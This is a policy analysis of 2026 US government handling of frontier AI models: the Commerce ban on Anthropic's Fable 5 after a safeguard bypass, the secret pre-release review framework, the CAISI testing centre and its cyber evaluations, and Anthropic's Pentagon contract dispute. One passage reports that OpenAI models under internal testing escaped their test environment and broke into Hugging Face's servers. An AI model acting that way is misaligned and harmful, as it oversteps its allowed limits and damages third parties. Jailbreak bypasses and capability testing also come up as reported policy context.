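- *A control on an emerging technology.* This could cover a model as such, whoever uses it. But it comes with a process of interagency review and public notice. House members asked Commerce whether it had followed that process in their June 18 *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Sam Liccardo's office posted.

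Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). He can only be right about the law if Commerce was relying on the first route. In that case, Commerce has to justify cutting off nurses and accountants under a rule about foreign spies.

Just Security predicted that courts would immediately block any permit system without plausible support in a statute. No court tested that prediction in the Fable 5 case, because Anthropic complied and negotiated. A lawsuit would have been difficult anyway, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, which leaves them narrower grounds for suing.

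### How Anthropic got its models back

Lutnick lifted the ban in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Commerce had examined the "diversion risks", the danger of a controlled product reaching people who shouldn't have it. Tech Policy Press reported that the approval also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

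The version that Anthropic hadn't opened to the public came back first. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who had access. Its return also helped the organisations that had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws. Axios noted that the shutdown had weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it says blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says that blocked requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and that the user gets a notice. The company still maintained that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work.

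Lutnick gave a vaguer account. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. In his June 26 letter, he had also written that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. He did not define any of these terms. Working with the government on "releases", for example, could mean phoning officials before each launch or giving them a right to delay it.

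### The directive beside Anthropic's proposal

In its reply to the ban, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The directive met almost none of the more specific safeguards Anthropic had published two days earlier.

| Safeguard Anthropic had proposed | What Commerce did | Met? |
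|---|---|---|
| A court imposes the penalty; emergency measures expire unless a court upholds them | Imposed the ban itself, "until further notice" | No |
| The agency acts only on listed violations, such as an evaluator's finding of catastrophic risk | Named no violation and gave no reason in the letter | No |
| The same standards apply to all equally capable models | Restricted one company's models | Doubtful |
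| The developer can quickly challenge the decision in court | Used a law that limits court review | No |

Anthropic's framework allowed emergency action before a court had ruled, so acting quickly would not by itself have violated it. But the ban lacked the expiry date and review by a judge that the framework called for. The public learned the terms only because Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on June 16, according to the Harvard Law Review essay on the ban.

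But the comparison also reveals a weakness in Anthropic's plan. The testers who examined Fable 5 before launch had found no universal jailbreak, and Anthropic considered the model safe to release. Under the framework, the agency would have had no listed violation to act on, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed on the market whatever Amazon discovered. That is a good result if Anthropic was right about the bypass, but if it was wrong, the government would have had to wait for the developer or its evaluator to change their minds. The plan would be better if it included a procedure for handling serious problems that outsiders find after release.

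The blocking power Anthropic proposed is graded *done by other means*, because Commerce showed that it could stop a model without the statute Anthropic wanted. The safeguards it proposed are graded *not taken up*. Commerce was hardly responding to the proposal, which was two days old and addressed mainly to Congress.

### OpenAI's turn

For two weeks, it was unclear whether officials had made a new policy or had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought that how officials treated OpenAI's next model settled the question.

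OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 before the launch. On June 26, the same day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It said the government had requested the limited release. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone. The risk consultancy RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI also said it didn't think this kind of process "should become the long-term default". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

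The two cases make officials look more even-handed than the letter to Anthropic did on its own. By the official's account, the government asked both companies to hold back a model. OpenAI agreed and waited 12 days. Anthropic refused and lost its models for longer, after customers had started to rely on them. Officials may still have treated Anthropic more harshly than they would another company that refused, but no other company is known to have refused.

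The handling of GPT-5.6 also differed greatly from OpenAI's own blueprint, which was only three and a half weeks old. Officials published no findings and had no legal deadline, and the company waited for their approval instead of making the final decision itself. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government records, alleges that the two sides negotiated a private agreement. The group made the allegation "on information and belief", meaning it has reason to think the claim is true but can't yet prove it.

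### Seven pages that the public can't read

Trump's order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework for early government access. The Office of the National Cyber Director sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider. The White House finished the framework on time. An official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

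On August 4, officials went through the framework at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Nvidia's staff also took part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials told the companies that the White House wouldn't publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported.

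*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (Axios, 2026) reports leaked details of the framework from people briefed on the meetings. They said a covered model must be closed (the public can't download it), have "state-of-the-art" capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". OpenAI had asked for clear criteria in June, and based on these accounts, that request is graded *not taken up*.

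Excluding open models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall them after release. Officials may have reasoned that the most capable American models were closed, or that a voluntary process would drive open developers away. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, was a well-known advocate of open models. He had met Trump and Lutnick in Washington the week before, though this doesn't prove that he influenced the exclusion.

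In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported in September, citing sources, that the framework has no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by models they haven't released yet. It also reported that the companies consulted on the framework were "essentially relying on memory" for its contents.

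Companies that weren't invited know even less. A start-up with a strong new model can't find out whether the model qualifies, what the government would do with it or how officials would protect the company's secrets. Semafor reported industry fears that this would keep such firms out of the process. Smaller developers also worry that by secretly choosing who gets models early, the government may be deciding who gets a commercial head start, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026).

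### The fight over the records

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued four agencies on September 1. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House still hadn't released the text. That month the two sides agreed on a narrower list of documents the government would look for, including the framework, the names of the trusted partners and anything on the legal authority for the process.

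In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a developer that takes part may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute tested Fable 5 before its launch.

On October 30 the government refused to hand over anything. It had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite the September agreement. The index that the government had to provide does reveal a little:

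- The framework is seven pages long, and its date is July 31.
- The only record on legal authority is a draft of Trump's order from May 24, nine days before he signed it, with discussion involving government lawyers.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI developers between June 25 and September 17, naming the partners that officials had cleared to receive a covered model before its release.

The government said that releasing the records could cause "grave damage to national security", and relied partly on an exemption for classified information. Yet in August, according to Protect Democracy, a White House official had defended the secrecy by saying that the government didn't have to "broadcast" material just because it was unclassified. The framework may have been classified later, or the official may have been mistaken. Protect Democracy had said that it wanted only the procedure, not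 the classified tests or thresholds. A court could still order the government to release some of the pages.

### How officials handled later releases

The 28 messages are the best public evidence of what happened after GPT-5.6. They average one every three days for twelve weeks. The first came more than a month before the framework, so officials were approving partners before they had finished the rules. The last came seven weeks after the framework, so the practice continued under it. The messages stop two days after the parties told the court which records they had agreed on, probably because the search ended then and not because the policy changed.

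The government said it withheld the messages because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted. So a developer seems to propose its own customers, and officials decide which of them may have the model early. Bot Mutiny points out that the government didn't identify the models or the developers. The messages don't show whether officials delayed any public release in the autumn, or whether a company went ahead without asking.

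### Licence or emergency measure?

Critics from different camps call the result de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation essay treats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation of its author's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that voluntary testing would become involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's process would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued that keeping the framework secret violates the rule of law.

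Other critics support a blocking power but object to how the government got one. Transformer called the ban "the worst version" of a licensing system because officials acted after the launch, without a formal test or an agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power with mandatory disclosure and court review. It warns that under secret rules, a president could approve his own party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other party's.

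The case for an emergency measure starts with how vulnerable American software was in June. In late May, maintainers still hadn't patched most of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic then released a model of the same class to what it described as hundreds of millions of people, outsiders found a way past one of its safeguards, and by the official's account the company wouldn't pause. If the bypass had been worse than it looked, no later fix could have undone an attack, whereas a mistaken ban would end in a few weeks. Export controls were the only tool that could take effect in an evening. Even the Center for American Progress acknowledges that the ban may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

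This defence is reasonable for the first weekend but weaker afterwards, because officials had time to publish a finding and didn't, and because the ban also took a powerful tool away from people repairing software. It doesn't explain GPT-5.6 very well either, since OpenAI waited for clearance even though nobody had reported a failure of that model's safeguards. Officials could consistently say that government computers needed protection from both models, but then their concern was with strong models in general, and requiring strong models to wait for approval is close to licensing them.

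The licensing label fits June and July better than the autumn. In those two months, officials forced Anthropic to withdraw models it had already released, and the company needed permission to bring them back. Officials also delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI held until it had permission. Since then, the evidence shows officials approving early partners, which Trump's order explicitly provided for. Developers of open models don't need to ask for permission. A company could show that the process is voluntary by turning down a request and releasing its model without consequences, but trying this would be a large risk after what happened to Fable 5.

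## What became of the federal testing centre that developers wanted strengthened?

The department that blocked Fable 5 also employs the government's testers of frontier models. They had apparently examined the model days before the ban, but they seem to have had little influence on the decision. Developers agree on federal testing more than on any other safety measure. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google asked for it in 2025, and OpenAI called for a stronger centre in June 2026. Since 2025 the centre has survived a new president, two name changes and the departure of two directors within three months, but it has gained no authority.

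### How the safety institute lost its name

The Biden administration founded the AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. The institute signed its first testing agreements in 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST, the institute's early work included draft guidelines, research on AI agents and a joint evaluation with its British counterpart.

After Trump returned to office, staff at the AI Safety Institute expected cuts. In Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), a former senior Commerce official warned that the government would lose track of what the most powerful models could do. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that by late May officials planned to give the institute that new name and largely the same responsibilities. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the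 name Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which left out "safety". MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported his complaint that officials had imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". FedScoop judged that the centre's main role had hardly changed.

The centre's mission did change slightly. According to NIST, it now concentrates on "demonstrable risks", a focus that suits cyberattacks better than dangers nobody has yet observed. It also has to protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. This could conflict with its testing, because if the centre reported a serious weakness in an American model, foreign governments could use the report to justify the rules it is supposed to resist.

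The centre got its second new name through an executive order of September 29, 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, so CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* says the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the change an attempt to rebrand AI while others were calling for limits on its development.

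### A four-day director and a deleted announcement

In April 2026, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run the centre, but he lasted only four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened to remove him, and that observers attributed this partly to its hostility towards Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites officials who said that Commerce had picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring process. The two accounts differ on who made the decision and why.

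On May 5, Fall announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Commerce had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Trump's action plan. The centre could now examine models from five of the leading American developers before and after release.

A few days later the announcement disappeared from the centre's website. Gold reports in *‘It feels like early COVID’* that the White House had asked for its removal because it would conflict with the order on frontier models that Trump was about to sign. Officials also told the centre to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from meetings between agencies. There is no sign that they cancelled the agreements.

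The conflict was mainly about who would do the testing. In May, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross proposed an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence, Lawfare reported. Others wanted the NSA to do the testing. CAISI's defenders replied that no other agency had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate dealings with companies. Trump's June 2 order let the NSA decide which models count. OpenAI's request that CAISI lead evaluations is therefore graded *not taken up*, although Transformer reported in July that CAISI would play a "crucial" part in the voluntary framework.

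### The order to stop publishing

On June 9, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out Trump's order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. Officials gave the instruction amid concern that people could misuse models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The centre could keep testing models and share its results inside the government.

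The pause was narrower than many accounts suggest, because the centre kept publishing assessments of Chinese models. It released an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on July 17 (NIST, 2026). Six days later, it published a joint assessment with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. No comparable report on a new American model appears to have come out since June.

Even the centre's reports on Chinese models came to cover less. Under Trump's action plan, the centre was supposed to check these models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained that the centre's latest reports no longer included such findings.

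Republicans objected too. In a letter sent on June 30, Senator Ted Budd accepted the NSA's new role but asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that public findings help other researchers build better tests and help businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out less than three weeks after he sent the letter. The letter may have helped bring about its release, or officials may never have meant the pause to cover Chinese models.

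### How the centre tests a model

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which describes two exercises, is a good example of the work.

In the first, ExploitBench, testers give a model 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the strongest models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

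The second exercise is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models did so in six and seven.

The testers turned off the outer safeguards on the American models because they couldn't measure how well a model could attack if it refused to try. The scores therefore show what a model can do, which may be far more than an ordinary customer can get from it. They also overstate the danger to a well-run company, because nobody defends the simulated network, the model isn't penalised for moves that would set off an alarm, and the designers made sure that the attack could be completed.

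The centre combines results from many tests into one scale, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger would have odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. Kimi K3's place on the scale is uncertain because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

Officials need to know how far Chinese models trail American ones before they decide how long to hold back an American model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cyber operations it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February 2026. On those tests, the best downloadable Chinese model was four to six months behind American models.

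### Is there a good case for secrecy?

Attackers can learn from a public report which model to use and which safeguards are weak. That was a reasonable worry in June, when maintainers still had hundreds of serious flaws to patch. Developers may also let testers see more if the results stay private. And the NSA's threshold is classified, so publishing a detailed score for every American model could help outsiders work it out.

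But the Kimi K3 report contained the kind of finding that, by this argument, should be kept secret. It was published four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and it said that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Officials evidently thought that some findings of this kind were not too dangerous to publish.

They could answer that secrecy protects nobody from a model that anyone can download, whereas an American company can repair its safeguards if it hears about a weakness first. That justifies delaying publication, and the centre could give developers time to fix a weakness before describing it in public, as security researchers commonly do with software makers. It doesn't justify withholding findings about general capabilities or about weaknesses that the developer has already fixed.

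OpenAI's blueprint, published a week before news of the pause, proposed requiring developers to publish the centre's findings along with their own response. The government did the opposite for American models, so the proposal on publication is graded *reversed*.

### Why the tests counted for little in June

Fall was reportedly briefed on the technical abilities of Anthropic's model, and his office seems to have tested it shortly before the June 12 ban, according to Transformer. But Politico, cited by Transformer, named seven people who weighed in on the response, including Lutnick, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and none were from the centre. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the Monday after the ban. Transformer attributes the return of the models to pressure on Commerce from Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

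The simplest explanation is that no official or company had a duty to listen to the centre. The White House had also kept it out of interagency meetings in May, so its scientists lacked the usual way to present findings to other departments. The officials who did have influence were fighting among themselves. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Cairncross thought Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was moving too slowly.

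Officials also had to decide whether the government should take the model away until its own computers were safer, which was one official's stated reason for the ban. A test can't settle that, though it can measure whether a bypass makes a model better at attacking software.

The government hasn't published the findings, so it isn't clear whether they were ignored. They may have supported the ban. Transformer points out that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI issued with their new models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That could mean CAISI found less. But Fable 5 came out on the day the Journal reported the pause, so CAISI may have found weaknesses that neither side could mention.

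### Thirty people and $15 million

Gold puts the centre's staff at roughly 30. IFP estimates that one technical expert costs about $350,000 a year, including overheads. Thirty of them would cost $10.5 million a year, not counting computing power, which is slightly more than Congress gives the centre. A loan from a federal technology fund has covered part of the gap.

| Yearly amount | What it represents |
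|---|---|
| $10 million | Congress's funding in each of the last three fiscal years |
| About $15 million | The 2026 funding plus half of the two-year loan |
| $20 million | The sum in a House bill |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal centre |
| $27 million | Trump's budget request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the work in the action plan |
| Roughly $80–90 million | The British institute, calculated from press comparisons |
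| About $100 million | What Representative Jay Obernolte thinks the centre needs |

The British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the American centre, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The figures differ because the Associated Press left out the loan. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million to match Britain as a share of government spending, but this comparison is misleading because testing a model doesn't cost more in a larger country.

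The British institute also appears to carry more weight in its own government, though it can't force a developer to do anything either. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and it works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. In July 2026 UK AISI also published detailed cyber results for two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Its example suggests that a testing body can matter without legal powers if ministers want its advice. But Britain has not yet faced a decision like the one on Fable 5, and the institute might have lost that argument as well.

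### Who does the centre answer to?

Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent head. The new director of NIST, Arvind Raman, was running it alongside his main job.

By then the White House was taking closer control. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on October 12 that three senior officials from the centre would move there and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, according to a Commerce official. If so, the White House was helping to run it from around the time Burns was removed. In November,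 two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting falls short of the transfer described in October, and it leaves outsiders unable to tell who can overrule a test result.

Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The centre was never strictly independent, since the president can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, but the distance between testers and policymakers still matters. For example, White House officials might ask a company to delay a model that testers then find is no more dangerous than one already on sale. Under the new arrangement, the testers would report this finding to the officials who asked for the delay. If the report stayed secret, nobody else could check what those officials did with it.

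The case for the arrangement is that keeping the centre at a distance from decision-makers had not worked well. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with Commerce showed why the centre's leaders should be closer to those who make AI decisions. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* places the White House at the centre of the response and describes power there as informal and quick to shift. Scientists outside that circle can produce excellent work that arrives too late or reaches the wrong person. Supporters also told the Associated Press that the centre could get more money by being nearer to Trump. These are good reasons to give testers a seat in the White House, but not to stop them publishing. The two changes together are more worrying than either would be alone.

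### Did the companies save it?

The companies' support probably helped the centre survive the threatened cuts of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI later renegotiated their agreements, although they could have withdrawn, and three more companies signed agreements. According to Gold, much of the industry still regards the centre as its natural point of contact in government.

A more cynical reading is that the centre survived because it had no authority. Developers got expert help and could say that the government had tested their models, without having to obey anyone. The White House kept a team of scientists who couldn't obstruct its decisions. This reading fits the outcome well, but it fits the companies' requests less well, since both OpenAI and Anthropic asked for compulsory evaluation in June 2026. They may have expected Congress to refuse, but the request was risky if they wanted to keep the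 centre weak.

The White House's motives are also mixed. Its 2027 budget request, prepared before Mythos, would almost double the centre's funding. In July, Kratsios told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Yet the administration didn't have to wait for Congress to provide more money. IFP notes that NIST has a research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of it flexible, and that Commerce has another fund for one-time investments. There is no public sign that officials used either source to expand the centre.

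The companies' wishes therefore explain the centre's survival better than its weakness. A struggle among officials over who would control testing mostly caused that weakness in 2026, and industry support did little to help the centre in that struggle. Developers agreed that the government should have capable testers, but not on who should lead them. By one account, some in industry had wanted the intelligence agencies to run the reviews.

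### Bills to give it a legal footing

No statute defines the centre's job, so a commerce secretary could close it or reassign its work. The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Obernolte, would write the centre's present role into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte proposed raising the sum to $100 million but withdrew the amendment. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the figure at $20 million.

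The bill would do more to protect the centre than to increase its authority. A future administration could not abolish it without Congress, and scientists might be more willing to work there. But developers could still refuse to submit models, and officials could still disregard the test results. The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some legislators have discussed the Energy, State or Defense departments, because Commerce's duty to promote business can conflict with a tester's duty to report bad news.

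Obernolte's broader draft with Lori Trahan, which would also preempt state AI laws, would go further by moving the centre out of NIST, though still within Commerce, and having it license the private organisations that audit frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could reject its advice. Most Democrats thought the preemption clause was too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress.

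Neither proposal is known to have got past the committee vote. This Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities.

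## Does a company's standing with the administration affect how its proposals are received?

The White House removed Collin Burns from the testing centre after four days, which observers attributed partly to hostility towards Anthropic, his former employer. If officials held that connection against him, they might also hold a company's reputation against its proposals. A testable hypothesis is that the same proposal does worse when it comes from a company the administration distrusts.

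The best evidence that standing matters would be a case where two companies made the same request and got different answers. Policy requests rarely produce such a case. If Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for federal testing, they get the same result whether or not officials set it up. Contracts are more useful because officials negotiate them with one company at a time. In February 2026 the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over two limits on the use of its models, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours.

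### The quarrel of October 2025

Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor by then. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that some fear of advanced AI is appropriate. David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, replied on X that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was hurting start-ups.

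Dario Amodei answered about a week later in a public statement. He wrote that Anthropic agreed with the administration on most AI policy, and cited the company's praise for the action plan and its work for the Pentagon. He denied that Anthropic wanted to harm start-ups, many of which were its customers, and noted that California's SB 53 exempted smaller developers.

Sacks objected both to what Anthropic wanted and to its supposed reasons for wanting it, and it is unclear from the exchange which bothered him more. Still, the exchange suggests that a company's standing could matter, because an official who thinks its warnings are a commercial strategy has a reason to discount them, even when they are accurate.

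### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The Pentagon had been a satisfied customer of Anthropic. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 made an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a model would direct deadly force without human control.

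In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Better engineering could resolve that objection but not the one to surveillance, which was that the law had not caught up with the technology. For example, an agency might lawfully hold people's travel records, purchases and public posts in separate places, and a model could combine them into a profile of every adult in a city.

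The Pentagon held that elected officials and military commanders decide how to fight, within limits set by Congress and the courts, and that a supplier may not add limits of its own. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business", but that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

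Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, also raised practical concerns. He said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. He also said that in a December meeting the company had suggested officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits, which would be impractical for a commander under fire.

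Anthropic called the first episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. Anthropic also couldn't have enforced its limits during an operation. The California court found that the company couldn't see the military's requests to Claude, change a model already in use or shut one down. The two limits were contractual promises that relied on the Pentagon keeping its word. The court's finding largely settles the practical worry about a sudden shutdown, but not the question of who should set the limits.

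### From a refused term to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since Hegseth would be treating the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

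Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Agencies with no part in the dispute, such as the Treasury and the government's personnel office, began cutting off Claude within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3.

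The designation was narrower than the announcement. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute let Hegseth bar contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* records that they had already told the court that contractors would not lose Pentagon work for using Claude on other projects. Anthropic still estimated that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

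In a four-page memo giving the reasons for the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown during the negotiations, first because of Anthropic's terms and then because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

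Hegseth had issued designations under two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the first designation, along with Trump's ban. The court's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) left the Pentagon free to switch to another supplier. On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the second designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the court upheld that designation 2–1.

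| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military procurement law that Congress first passed around 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a supply chain risk? | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its use |
| Does the law require bad intent? | Yes | No |
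| Did the Pentagon give proper notice? | No, it should have warned Anthropic first | Any error was harmless, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |
| Why did officials act? | Largely because Anthropic criticised them in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation stands |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the two statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law. The majority wrote that the definition in the newer one "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It accepted that Anthropic might have no hidden switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

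The courts conflict on the last question in the table, which matters most here. Both courts agreed that the Constitution protects a company's advocacy on AI safety. Lin asked whether officials would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly, and concluded that they wouldn't have. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without complaint. Nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public, and the punishment came a day after Amodei's statement. The government's explanation also changed. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he described only a risk from future updates.

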